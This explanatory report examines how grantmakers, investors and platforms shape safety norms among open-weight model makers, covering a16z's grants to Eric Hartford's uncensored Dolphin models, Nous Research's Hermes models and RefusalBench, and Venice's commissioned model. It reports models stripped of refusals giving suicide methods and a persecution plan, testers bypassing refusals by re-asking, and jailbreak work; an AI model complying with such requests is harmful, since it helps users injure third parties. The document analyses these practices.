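# How Grantmakers and Investors Shape Safety Norms in Open-Weight Model Communities

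## Who pays for open-weight models, and how money could change their safety

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download and run. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output for a given input. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer knowing, change it, and share the changed version. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model.

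Most sharing of open weights happens on Hugging Face, a website run by an American startup of the same name. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models there. Companies made some of them, but hobbyists, students and volunteer groups made many more, usually by altering a model that somebody else had trained. Their views on what to remove, restrict, test or disclose before uploading a model therefore have a good deal of influence on what it will help a stranger do. They also need computing power, storage and sometimes a salary, and whoever provides these may influence those decisions.

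### From developer to user

The first step, training a base model from scratch on a very large body of text or images, is the expensive one, and investors often pay for it well before customers do. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025. It went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a market value of $7 billion, and by mid-July it was worth $65 billion, roughly 600 times its 2025 revenue. Governments also pay for some base models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a Swiss public consortium that trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, only the most successful releases get any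 adoption, which will push many small and mid-sized developers towards a niche or a different business plan.

A fine-tuner then trains the base model further on chosen data. The resulting model, called a fine-tune, might write better Japanese, play a character in a story, or answer questions that the original refused. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of the original training, particularly with methods that adjust only a small set of added weights, and one person can often do it on a rented chip. *Anatomy* found 146 derivatives of IBM's granite-3.1 on Hugging Face. Fine-tuners use their own money, donations, grants, or free computing time from a sponsor.

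Large models in their original form do not fit on ordinary computers. Repackagers compress them, mostly by storing each weight at lower precision, or convert them to a format that a popular program reads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that three repackagers (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads in the last year of the data. Repackagers seldom try to change a model's behaviour, but their choices determine which models reach people without servers.

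The hosting site stores and distributes all these versions. Hugging Face charges nothing to share most public models, so its investors and paying customers cover the storage and bandwidth. The last cost falls on the user, who buys hardware or rents a model that someone else runs. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of about 1,400 developers, infrastructure and computing costs were the most common difficulty with open models, at 27%. Renting can still be very cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the cost of a long simulated cyberattack at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

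Longpre and colleagues found that, among the most heavily downloaded models, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual accounts' share rose from about 17% to 39%. Downloads are only a rough proxy for use, though the study counted at most one per user per day. Governments and newspapers have little leverage over an individual with no legal department or shareholders, though that person may still have a sponsor.

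The model card released with the weights describes how the model was made, its uses, limits and licence, and often thanks whoever funded it. The licence sets out what people may do with the weights. A use-restricted licence lets people copy and change the model but forbids listed uses. For example, *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) notes that Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an acceptable use policy. A developer can also gate a model, so that users must accept conditions or get approval before they download it. However, anyone who has downloaded the model can post an ungated copy elsewhere, leaving the licence as the only restriction.

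### Why people value open weights, and why they worry

According to AISI, users can host open-weight models privately without sending data back to the provider, adapt them to particular tasks, and build on a stable version that no provider can alter or retire. Some safety research also needs direct access to weights. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, found that 79% of the developers it surveyed use open models and 71% use closed ones. Its examples include a New Zealand broadcaster's speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a model that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves on a phone with no signal.

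Public weights create the risks as well as the benefits. Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, and a developer who also controls the servers can add filters, monitoring and bans. Once the weights are public, anyone running the model can leave out those added safeguards and can often easily reverse the refusals. The community calls a model altered or trained to refuse little or nothing "uncensored", and free tools have made such models cheap to produce. Nobody can take back a bad release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that in October 2026 the research group used the open model GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public, but had not yet reached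 users, into working one-click attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

How much this matters depends on how good open models are, and they are now close behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to match each leading open model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI had measured an average lag of four months.

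Other tests give longer gaps. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. On cyber skills, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found six to seven in October. Some of the spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide to real ability. Even eight months gives defenders little time to prepare. For hobbyists, the relevant gap is between the frontier and models that fit on a home graphics card, which Epoch AI found in August 2025 catch up within a year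 or less.

### How to observe a safety norm

A safety norm is a shared expectation about what makers should remove, restrict, test or disclose before they release a model. It does not always favour caution. In parts of the community, people expect a good model to answer everything and complain if its maker leaves refusals in place. Nobody can observe an expectation directly, but releases and the rules around them provide evidence of it.

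The refusal rate is the most direct of these. A tester sends a model a fixed set of harmful requests and counts how many it declines. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a series of offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The rate can vary considerably with the test method, including how many attempts the tester makes. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

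In the sample that Longpre and colleagues examined closely, models with no documented licence accounted for 31% of downloads in 2025, and models under open-use licences accounted for 55%. Models with an acceptable use policy accounted for just under 10%, down from 14.5% in 2023, although the paper's discussion describes use-condition licences as increasing. Gated models accounted for under 4%. The typical download therefore comes with no gate and no list of forbidden uses. Where a list exists, it is evidence of what the maker wanted to be seen asking of users, which may differ from what users do.

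Model cards show what makers disclose. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to about 40% in 2025. This may reflect a weakening norm of disclosure, but some of the fall could have happened even if no maker's views on disclosure changed, because different kinds of models became popular. The popular models of 2022 were mostly small tools for sorting and searching text, while many of the popular models of 2025 generate text, images or video.

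Moderation records are the notices, public discussions and rule changes that remain after a hosting site removes or hides a model. They are the least complete evidence, because a site can delete a page without explaining why. But they are dated, so researchers can compare a rule change with changes in the site's finances that month.

### Five routes from money to norms

A funder is anyone who gives money or computing to a project, whether as a grant, an investment or a sponsorship. Funders can affect norms in at least five ways, if one counts companies that supply hosting or payment services among them:

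1. Choosing whom to fund. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave a grant to Eric Hartford, a developer who was already publishing uncensored models.
2. Paying for work that would otherwise not happen. Training a model from scratch on filtered data, to see whether its safeguards survive later fine-tuning, costs more than most volunteers can raise.
3. Attaching conditions. A public computing centre could offer a laboratory free time on its machines provided that the laboratory publishes safety tests with the model.
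4. Setting hosting or payment rules. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, tightened its content rules in 2025 under pressure from payment companies.
5. Owning the platform. Nvidia, the chip maker, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, and an owner can rewrite the rules for everyone who uploads.

Funding conditions are likely to work better on base models than on fine-tunes, because base models cost far more to make. A funder who declines to support an uncensored fine-tune prevents very little, since someone else can make it over a weekend. Few organisations can afford to train a base model, and a condition set at that stage carries into every later version until a fine-tuner undoes it. Hosting and payments are concentrated in a few companies, so one company's rule can affect thousands of model makers it never funded, though not the copies people have already downloaded.

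### Telling influence from selection

Funders choose projects that already suit them, so a model's behaviour will match its funder's views even if the funding didn't change that behaviour. Suppose a foundation picks ten developers because it likes their earlier work, and all ten then release models that refuse almost nothing. They would probably have released much the same models without the foundation, perhaps later or in smaller sizes. Developers also choose funders, and those who want no conditions apply to funders that impose none.

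Funders can still change a community's common practice by choosing whom to fund, even if no individual changes their views. If money goes to only one kind of developer, those developers can afford to build larger models, release more often and answer users' questions, and newcomers copy what they see most. A funder may deserve some responsibility for the resulting change, but that is a different claim from saying that the funder persuaded or obliged anybody. Supporting it requires evidence of how the funded models spread and whether others imitated them.

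The evidence that funders influence safety norms varies a lot in quality. An acknowledgment on a model card shows who paid and little else. Written terms are better evidence if someone checked whether the recipient kept to them. Developers have reasons to insist on their independence and funders have reasons to claim results, so their own accounts should be read with care. The most convincing cases are where an outsider sets a deadline the developers did not want and the rules change just before it expires.

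It helps to separate four questions: who paid or hosted; on what terms; what the community released, restricted or disclosed afterwards that it had not before; and what would probably have happened anyway. The last can't be answered with certainty, but some comparisons are usually possible: with the developer's earlier releases, with similar developers who got no money, and with what people did once the money stopped.

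## Andreessen Horowitz's grants and the Dolphin models

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms. On August 30, 2023, it began giving grants to people who build or improve open models outside the big laboratories. *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) announced the programme and listed examples of the work they valued. The second was "removing censorship from LLM outputs" (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots). Others included training models to follow instructions, making them run on weaker machines, and studying their security.

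Developers of uncensored models call refusals "censorship", and a16z adopted the term without comment. But the firm justified the grants mostly on financial grounds. Even fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power, and small teams often can't afford to finish or maintain their projects. The firm took no stake in return, so recipients did not have to make a profit.

### Who received the grants

a16z announced further rounds in December 2023 and June 2025. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 339*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, listed the first round's eight projects by kind of work. *Boosting Open Source AI* named the second round's seven recipients, and Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025), in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, named the third round's eight. The table sorts all 23 awards.

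| Kind of work | August 2023 | December 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning uncensored models | Eric Hartford | – | – |
| Other fine-tuning, and training data | Four projects: instruction-tuning on synthetic data, a synthetic data pipeline, models for particular industries, new fine-tuned language models | Common Crawl | – |
| Tools for training, repackaging and running models | Tom Jobbins (repackaging), oobabooga (chat interface), a library for running models at high speed | Axolotl, SkyPilot | SGLang, Ostris, Open WebUI |
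| Benchmarks and evaluation | – | LMSys | SWE-Bench, ARC Prize |
| Image, animation and other models | – | LLaVA, Deforum, Lucidrains | – |
| Experiments on how models behave | – | – | Pliny, Janus, Andy Ayrey (truth_terminal) |

Some of these placements are arguable, since LMSys, for instance, also makes models and software for running them. But only one award had uncensoring as its stated purpose, while eight went to tools. The closest to that in the later rounds was the 2025 grant to Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher known for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. The number of awards may not reflect how the money was divided. According to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, a September 2023 news article, the firm did not say how much the first recipients would get.

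General-purpose tools also help people make and use uncensored models. Hartford trained his Dolphin models with Axolotl, Jobbins repackaged them, and 404 Media's reporter ran one in oobabooga's interface. By the end of 2023, a16z had supported every step from making an uncensored model to chatting with it on a home computer, although the same tools work just as well with models that refuse some requests.

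### Hartford's models and the terms of the grant

Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, was releasing uncensored models before the programme existed. In *Uncensored Models* (May 2023), he linked to four of them and explained how he had made them. Dolphin, which followed that summer, began as an open imitation of Orca, a Microsoft project that trained a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations. Hartford filtered the refusals out of Dolphin's training data.

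Hartford told 404 Media that a16z had paid for the computing needed to finish Dolphin. "They have no control of the project," he said. The only condition was that a16z could decide whether he should thank it in the model card and the release announcement. The firm also planned a dinner where recipients could meet, hoping that some of them would think of startup ideas.

This is the recipient's account, and a16z did not immediately respond to 404 Media's request for comment. The account is consistent with the model cards, where Hartford repeatedly thanks the firm. If he described the stipulation correctly, a16z could have kept its name off an uncensored model and chose not to. That choice is some evidence of the firm's attitude toward such models, but the terms gave it no control over what the model would refuse or what testing Hartford did.

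### The case for leaving alignment to the operator

Hartford uses "alignment" to mean the training that makes a model follow somebody's idea of acceptable behaviour. He argues that many open chat models acquired theirs from ChatGPT, because in 2023 their developers trained them on questions and answers generated with it. Some of the answers were refusals, so the new models learned to refuse similar requests. In Hartford's view, they also picked up the outlook of American popular culture and a liberal political bias, and people with other outlooks should be able to choose a different model.

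Hartford gave three more reasons. Refusals get in the way of lawful uses, such as writing a murderous character in a novel, erotic role-play, or reading about a dangerous subject out of curiosity. Owners should control what runs on their own machines: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." And people who want to add their own rules need to start with a model that doesn't have somebody else's, an approach he called composable alignment.

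He objected to putting restrictions into the weights. He told 404 Media that if the service provider added them instead, a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each have an AI that suited them. He did not object to restrictions on public services, and he thought OpenAI's alignment was pretty good for a popular chatbot that anyone could use.

An operator can add a rule by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's messages, whereas Hartford needed a training run to remove a trained refusal. A charity or company also risks its reputation if it leaves the rules out. The argument is much weaker for a person running the model alone at home, because the operator and user are the same person and no one else can add a safeguard. For that case, Hartford appeals to ownership and to the principle that users are responsible for what they do with a model,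 as they would be with a knife or a car.

How far that principle goes depends on how much harm one user can do to other people. In 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used an open model to build attacks on Firefox, which suggests that one user can do much more harm than in 2023. Hartford also wanted to remove biased answers along with refusals. A commenter on Hartford's post objected that someone has to decide which answers are biased, so the filtering might just replace one slant with another.

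### 404 Media's tests

The reporter asked ChatGPT and two of Hartford's models a few questions. ChatGPT declined to answer a question about suicide methods. The Dolphin model gave a warning and a hotline number, then described methods when the reporter insisted. Asked for a plan to round up Jews in the United States, Dolphin explained what was wrong with the question and, when pressed further, suggested which government agencies would have to cooperate. WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, one of Hartford's older models, answered with a plan for detaining undocumented people. It also described a claim about race and intelligence as controversial but partly supported by evidence, while Dolphin rejected the claim as a myth.

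So few questions can show what a persistent user could get out of the models, but not how often the models would comply. The answers also suggest that "uncensored" covers a range of behaviour, since Dolphin was more cautious than its predecessor. 404 Media criticised one of the most influential investors in technology for backing such models when nobody knew what wide access to them would do. But it did not argue for closed AI. It acknowledged that outsiders cannot properly check OpenAI's models for bias, and quoted Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation, who studies bias in training data, on the value of at least being able to inspect an open dataset.

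The Dolphin version in these tests, dolphin-llama2-7b, came out on August 6, over three weeks before a16z announced the grants. Its page on Featherless, a company that hosts open models, credits a different sponsor (*Dolphin-Llama2-7b*, 2023). Hartford had told the reporter that a16z sponsored Dolphin as a project, so the choice of model was reasonable, but the answers the headline was based on are weak evidence of what a16z funded.

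### What Dolphin's model cards show

Dolphin has had many sponsors. The A100, H100, H200, B200 and L40 in this list are Nvidia chips for data centres:

- On an early Dolphin card from July 2023, the team thanked EdenCoder and chirper.ai for financial sponsorship. Training took about 600 hours on eight H100s.
- a16z sponsored the training of Dolphin 2.2 70B later that year, which took five days on four A100s.
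- Hartford and Fernandes, in *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2*, thanked Convai for sponsoring two days on four A100s.
- Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes, in *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 70b* (2024), credited Crusoe Cloud with eight H100s for 2.5 days.
- Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury, in *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, thanked Crusoe Cloud for 16 L40s, Akash for eight H100s, Lazarus for 16 more, Cerebras for help in labelling data, and a16z for its earlier grant.
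- Iambackup, in *Dolphin X1 8B GGUF*, re-posted the card of a model from October 2025. Deepinfra had provided eight B200s and Lium eight H200s.
- Targon provided eight B200s for Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* (2026), made with the AI company Venice.

Most of the later sponsors gave computing power rather than money. Companies that rent out chips have a reason to do this, since fine-tuners are potential customers. In a guide published in January 2026, Hartford thanks Hot Aisle, which lends him AMD chips, and encourages readers to rent from it and mention his name. He also counts himself among researchers who work without venture funding or corporate backing, which is true only if grants and donated chips don't count.

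Hartford gave nearly the same warning on the model cards for Dolphin 2.2, 2.6 and 2.9, even as the main sponsor changed from a16z to Convai to Crusoe Cloud. He said that he had filtered the training data to remove alignment and bias, and that the model would comply even with unethical requests. He advised users to "implement your own alignment layer" before offering the model as a service.

The warning is missing from the Dolphin 3.0 card, where Hartford and colleagues presented control over alignment as an advantage for businesses ("You decide the alignment") and recommended using a system prompt to set the model's tone and guidelines. The later X1 cards contain much the same text. Crusoe Cloud sponsored both 2.9 and 3.0, so a change of sponsor doesn't explain the missing warning very well. The new pitch to business customers explains it better. Hartford and his collaborators kept linking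 to *Uncensored Models* and placing responsibility on the user throughout.

In the newer cards, the developers also advertise low refusal as a measure of quality. Dolphin X1 8B had a pass rate of 96% on about 4,500 commonly refused prompts. *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano*, a card re-posted by Iambackup, reports that the model answered 100% of a test set, compared with 77% for a preview of the model family the developers had modified and 11% for GPT-5. These are the developers' own tests, but they are good evidence of what the developers think their users want. In both cards, the developers still thank a16z for making Dolphin 1.0 possible.

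### The grant to TheBloke

Tom Jobbins, known online as TheBloke, was among the best-known repackagers of models at the time, and he received his grant for that work. He had already converted *Eric Hartford's 'uncensored' WizardLM 30B GGML* before the grants began. The July 2023 Dolphin card lists him as a team member, and Hartford thanked him in the project's announcement for "quantizing and amplifying". Quantizing is the usual way to compress a model.

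Dolphin 2.2 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. TheBloke's version, *dolphin-2.2-70B-GGUF*, offered files from 29 to 73 gigabytes, and he recommended one of 41 gigabytes as a good balance of size and quality. A well-equipped desktop computer can run that file, though slowly. Hugging Face showed 706 downloads in a month for his version and 99 for the original.

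Jobbins credited a16z at the top and bottom of the page and thanked more than 100 Patreon supporters by name. He also copied Hartford's whole model card, including the warning about an alignment layer, so in this case at least, the original disclosure accompanied the repackaged weights.

The grant helped uncensored models reach people who could not have run the originals, but Jobbins was not the only person able to repackage them. In data from January 2024 to March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that the account mradermacher had made 36% of the repackaged copies of uncensored models on Hugging Face. Jobbins's account, TheBloke, was not among the five largest repackagers, and the supply of these copies no longer depended on him.

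### What 480 chip-hours cost

Dolphin 2.9's model card lists eight H100s running for 2.5 days, which is 8 × 2.5 × 24 = 480 chip-hours. Rental prices in 2024 varied a lot between companies and contracts. On a rough assumption of $2 to $5 per H100 per hour, Crusoe Cloud's donation was worth $960 to $2,400.

More recently, Hartford wrote in January 2026 that Hot Aisle was renting out AMD's MI300X, a rival to the H100, for $1.99 an hour. At that rate, 480 hours would cost $955. The MI300X has more than twice the H100's memory and may need more or less time for the same training, so this figure gives only the order of magnitude.

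Many software engineers could pay such a bill, and a small group of donors certainly could. The figure leaves out failed runs, testing, the cost of the training data (some of it generated with GPT-4) and Hartford's time. Even if these made the total several times higher, any of a dozen cloud companies could cover it with idle machines. A sponsor's refusal to support Dolphin 2.9 on safety grounds would probably have delayed it only slightly.

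The original Dolphin was a bigger project. If the 600 hours on its model card are elapsed time, training took 4,800 chip-hours, which would cost $9,600 to $24,000 at the same assumed prices, and H100s were scarce in 2023. Hartford estimated that training WizardLM-7B-Uncensored took perhaps 26 hours on four A100s, or 104 chip-hours. He could evidently make small uncensored models before the grant, but a project on Dolphin's scale was much harder for one person to finance.

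The a16z grant probably mattered most by adding to Hartford's capacity to develop models. His later model cards credit it with making Dolphin 1.0 possible and with getting his home laboratory started. The money for the laboratory may have had a longer effect than any single training run, because a developer with his own hardware can experiment without finding a sponsor each time. It isn't clear how much of Dolphin 1.0's cost a16z covered, since EdenCoder and chirper.ai also contributed. Other sponsors could have supplied most of what the grant added, and several later did.

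### Standing and reach

A grant from a famous investor may also make a developer, or a kind of work, more respectable. a16z had listed uncensoring alongside security research. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, saw the programme as part of a "culture war" within AI, in which a16z had joined those who think AI is safest when models are spread widely. In Clark's view, the grants would help the firm look like a friend of the little guy. Anthropic is on the other side of that dispute, but a16z's announcement makes Clark's reading plausible. The firm has also invested in the image-model site Civitai.

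Hartford already had a reputation before the grant, however. Analytics India Magazine's *Uncensored Models Outperform Aligned Language Models* placed his earlier Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored among the top models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and mentioned that he had got into trouble for releasing it. Dolphin had also attracted sponsors by early August 2023, before a16z announced its grant. Later sponsors may have found the project easier to support because a16z already had, and Dolphin's developers evidently still think a16z's name is worth displaying. But Hartford had formed his views on refusals, and built his first models on them, before he received the grant.

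Dolphin became very widely used. 10a Labs, a security company, searched public code on GitHub and used an AI classifier to find applications that integrate or recommend an uncensored model. It found 1,643, of which Dolphin powered 499, or 30%. Those 499 include two tools by one GitHub user, one for hacking and one for generating malware. The figure is a count of projects rather than people, and many small GitHub projects have hardly any users.

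10a Labs attributes Dolphin's share mainly to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama's catalogue includes Dolphin by default, so a developer can add it to an application with one command. The second reason is that Hartford has published so much, with 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face. a16z's grant may have contributed to that output, especially early on, but there is no sign that it influenced Dolphin's inclusion in Ollama's catalogue. Without the grant, Dolphin would probably have arrived somewhat later, or in fewer sizes, but with the same refusals removed.

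## Nous Research, Venice and the market for models that refuse less

a16z gave Hartford money and got a line of thanks on a model card. Investors who buy part of a company need it to become more valuable, and customers pay only while they like the product. Neither group has to care about refusals to affect them. If models that refuse less sell better, a company that lives on investment and sales has a reason to make them, and a reason to stop once buyers want something else. Two companies have built part of their business on such models: Nous Research, an American startup that makes the Hermes series, and Venice.ai, which sells access to many models, some of them uncensored.

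### How Nous raised its money

Nous began in 2022 as a group of volunteers who met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter and fine-tuned models such as Meta's Llama, according to *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* (Schwartz, 2025). Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote that these fine-tunes had "an excellent reputation" and often ranked highly on leaderboards.

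In January 2024, the investment firms Distributed Global and OSS Capital led a $5.2 million seed round for Nous Research. People at AI companies such as Together AI and Etched put in smaller sums (CypherHunter's *Nous Research raised $5.2 million in a Seed funding round* lists them). Seed funding eventually reached about $20 million. In April 2025, the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm supplied nearly all of a $50 million round. Nous planned to train models on spare computers around the world, using the Solana blockchain to coordinate the work and pay the owners. Schwartz's source put the "token valuation" at $1 billion. That figure is based on cryptocurrency that Nous might issue, so it isn't directly comparable with an ordinary company valuation.

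In July 2026, Nous was finalising a round of at least $75 million led by Robot Ventures, according to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026). Nous announced in October that it had raised $90 million. The investors included Nvidia, Microsoft's venture fund M12, Samsung, Robot Ventures, Union Square Ventures, Y Combinator and Menlo Ventures, according to Dina's *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (2026). The Wall Street Journal put the company's value at $1.5 billion.

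The new money is for a business version of Hermes Agent, a free program that carries out tasks for its user and remembers past projects. Nous released the free version in February 2026 and says it has been copied more than 24 million times since. Users choose which model the agent runs, and how often it refuses requests depends largely on that model, which Nous may not have made.

### What Nous means by "neutral"

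*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Hermes 4 models as "neutrally-aligned". Its comparisons with other models on role-play, political analysis and conversations with a simulated distressed user suggest what this means. Most models showed what the report calls policy rigidity, putting the developer's rules first even when the prompt was plainly fictional. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often stressed that they were AIs or reworked their answers to fit safety rules, while Hermes 4 more often stayed in character.

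Hermes 4 also responded more strongly to instructions. When the team used a system prompt to discourage flattery, most models dropped some polite phrases, but Hermes 4's written reasoning changed too. A neutral model in this sense has few values of its own that could conflict with the user's. Nous Research makes the same point on the card for the 14-billion-weight version, describing the model as "aligned to you". The developers made these observations themselves from a small number of prompts, so the results illustrate their aim but are weak evidence that they achieved it.

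A month after the 2026 round, Nous released a model that is hard to call neutral. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes how the company further trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B "to reinforce Western values". Nous argued that the leading laboratories share one worldview, that systems built on it could all fail in the same way, and that developers should make models that fit their own values. Arete is consistent with Hermes if the underlying principle is that whoever has the weights should choose the values. That principle differs from neutrality, since Nous chose which values Arete would reinforce.

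### How RefusalBench works

Teknium and colleagues built a test called RefusalBench to measure how often a model refuses requests. Its 166 prompts cover 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was a refusal. Scores are averages over five runs, and a higher score normally means fewer refusals.

Scoring is reversed in three categories, where a refusal earns credit. These are harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. The table gives scores for some open-weight models with and without "reasoning", in which a model writes out its working before answering.

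| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 | 39.9 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.2 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34.3 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | – |
| Cogito 405B | 15.4 | 12.1 |

Among closed models, xAI's Grok 4 scored 51.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.2, Opus 4.1 15.4 and GPT-5 11.3. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b had the lowest score, 4.8. Nous's training clearly made a large difference. Hermes 4 14B, which started from Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, scored 32 points more than Alibaba's own finished version. Hermes 4 405B and Cogito 405B, both fine-tunes of Llama, scored more than 40 points apart. Grok 4's score suggests that closed developers compete for the same users. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones could score quite differently.

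Nous Research later reported that Hermes 4.3, a 36-billion-weight successor, had the best RefusalBench result of any popular open or closed model.

The three reversed categories have a limited effect on the score. If the prompts are spread evenly and count equally, a model that complied with everything would get 29 of the 32 categories right and score about 91, well above any Hermes 4 model, even though it would help with trafficking. A model that refused everything would score about 9. gpt-oss-20b scored lower than that, so either the spread is uneven or the judge did not count some of its cautious answers as refusals. For example, the judge might not count a supportive reply to someone who mentions suicide as a refusal.

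A single number also can't distinguish a model that answers harmless questions other models wrongly refuse from one that gives useful help with a crime. The judge checks for refusals, so a vague or wrong answer counts the same as a competent one. Separate scores for needless refusals and dangerous help would be more informative and would let a developer improve one without worsening the other.

### Low refusal as a mark of quality

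The technical report puts RefusalBench under "Alignment", beside tests of whether a model follows instructions, and counts a higher score as better. It is the only one of the four tests in that group that Hermes 4 405B leads. Many safety researchers would read a high score as a sign of poor alignment. On the model card, Nous lists "reduced refusal rates" among the improvements over Hermes 3 and advertises the benchmark result as helpfulness "without censorship".

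RefusalBench could affect other developers even if they don't share Nous's views. It gives them a target and gives users a quick way to rank models, and a developer who wants to beat Hermes on it needs a model that refuses less. Dolphin's recent model cards report similar scores from its developers' own tests. It is unclear whether RefusalBench has changed what other developers release, and demand for uncensored models predates it.

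The Hermes 4 14B card has no section on risks or limitations, and nothing like the alignment-layer warning on Hartford's earlier cards. Hugging Face showed 196,347 downloads of the model in a month.

### Did the investors ask for this?

Nous objected to refusals before Paradigm invested. In a 2024 post introducing Hermes 3, listed on Nous Research's *Nous Blog*, it complained that many closed models "refuse to answer simple questions" and impose an authority's morality. Nous already had seed investors by then. For the period before they invested, the evidence is a recollection by its chief executive, Dillon Rolnick, who wrote in 2026 that Nous started out by fine-tuning Llama models to follow each user's views. Rolnick was announcing a funding round and had an interest in telling a consistent story, but his account fits the company's later work.

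After the Paradigm round, Nous Research's position on refusals stayed much the same, but the company promoted it more systematically, with a benchmark and a score. Nous announced Hermes 4 as "unencumbered by censorship". The technical report leaves Hermes 3 out of its comparisons, so it isn't clear how much refusals fell between the two versions.

The investors gave other reasons for investing. Arjun Balaji, a partner at Paradigm, praised Nous's "open, community-oriented approach" as a contrast to closed laboratories. In 2026, Nous promised business customers a choice of models by price and purpose, privacy, and ownership of their company's knowledge. Neither Schwartz nor Dina mentions a condition about refusals. Investment terms are often private, so one could exist, but there is little reason to suspect it when the founders already wanted the same thing. The investors probably agreed with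 Nous's position or didn't mind it.

The investors' interests are easier to see in how Nous trains its models. Nous trained Hermes 4.3 twice, once in the ordinary way and once across 24 groups of machines coordinated through the Solana blockchain, using a method that reduces the data the groups have to exchange. It made the second version its main release. Paradigm had backed this kind of training, but Nous had the idea first. Its co-founder Karan Malhotra told Schwartz that the team had hesitated to use a blockchain until its own research made distributed training practical.

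Investment also paid for a larger training run. Training Hermes 4 405B took 71,616 hours of Nvidia B200 time, about 150 times the chip-hours of Dolphin 2.9, which used older chips. Few sponsors would donate that much computing. Nous did accept free computing for smaller jobs, such as generating training data and running tests. It had also fine-tuned a 405-billion-weight Llama for Hermes 3 before Paradigm invested, but Hermes 4 used about five times as many training examples as Hermes 3. Without Paradigm's money, Nous would probably have released a less capable Hermes 4 that refused about as often.

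Customers may have more influence from now on. A bank using an agent to answer clients probably wants firm limits on what the agent will discuss, while a security company testing its own network may want very few. If most of Nous's revenue comes from customers like the bank, low refusal could become a minor feature or an option customers switch on.

### Venice's commission

Venice commissioned Dolphin's creator to make Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, a version of a Mistral model with its refusals removed. Venice reported that the model refused 2.2% of requests. 10a Labs describe Venice as a marketplace offering 144 models for text, images, video and audio, including mainstream ones such as Claude and Gemini. Uncensored models are one product line. Venice Uncensored 1.1 cost $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), while a version for role-play cost $0.50.

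The commissioned model spread beyond paying customers. It was available on Hugging Face, where 10a Labs had found 73 repackaged copies by March 2026. Their makers included mradermacher, the largest repackager of uncensored models. The average uncensored model in the study had 2.4 copies. Most such models attract little interest, which pulls the average down, but even the originals from huihui-ai, another prolific producer, had only about nine copies each.

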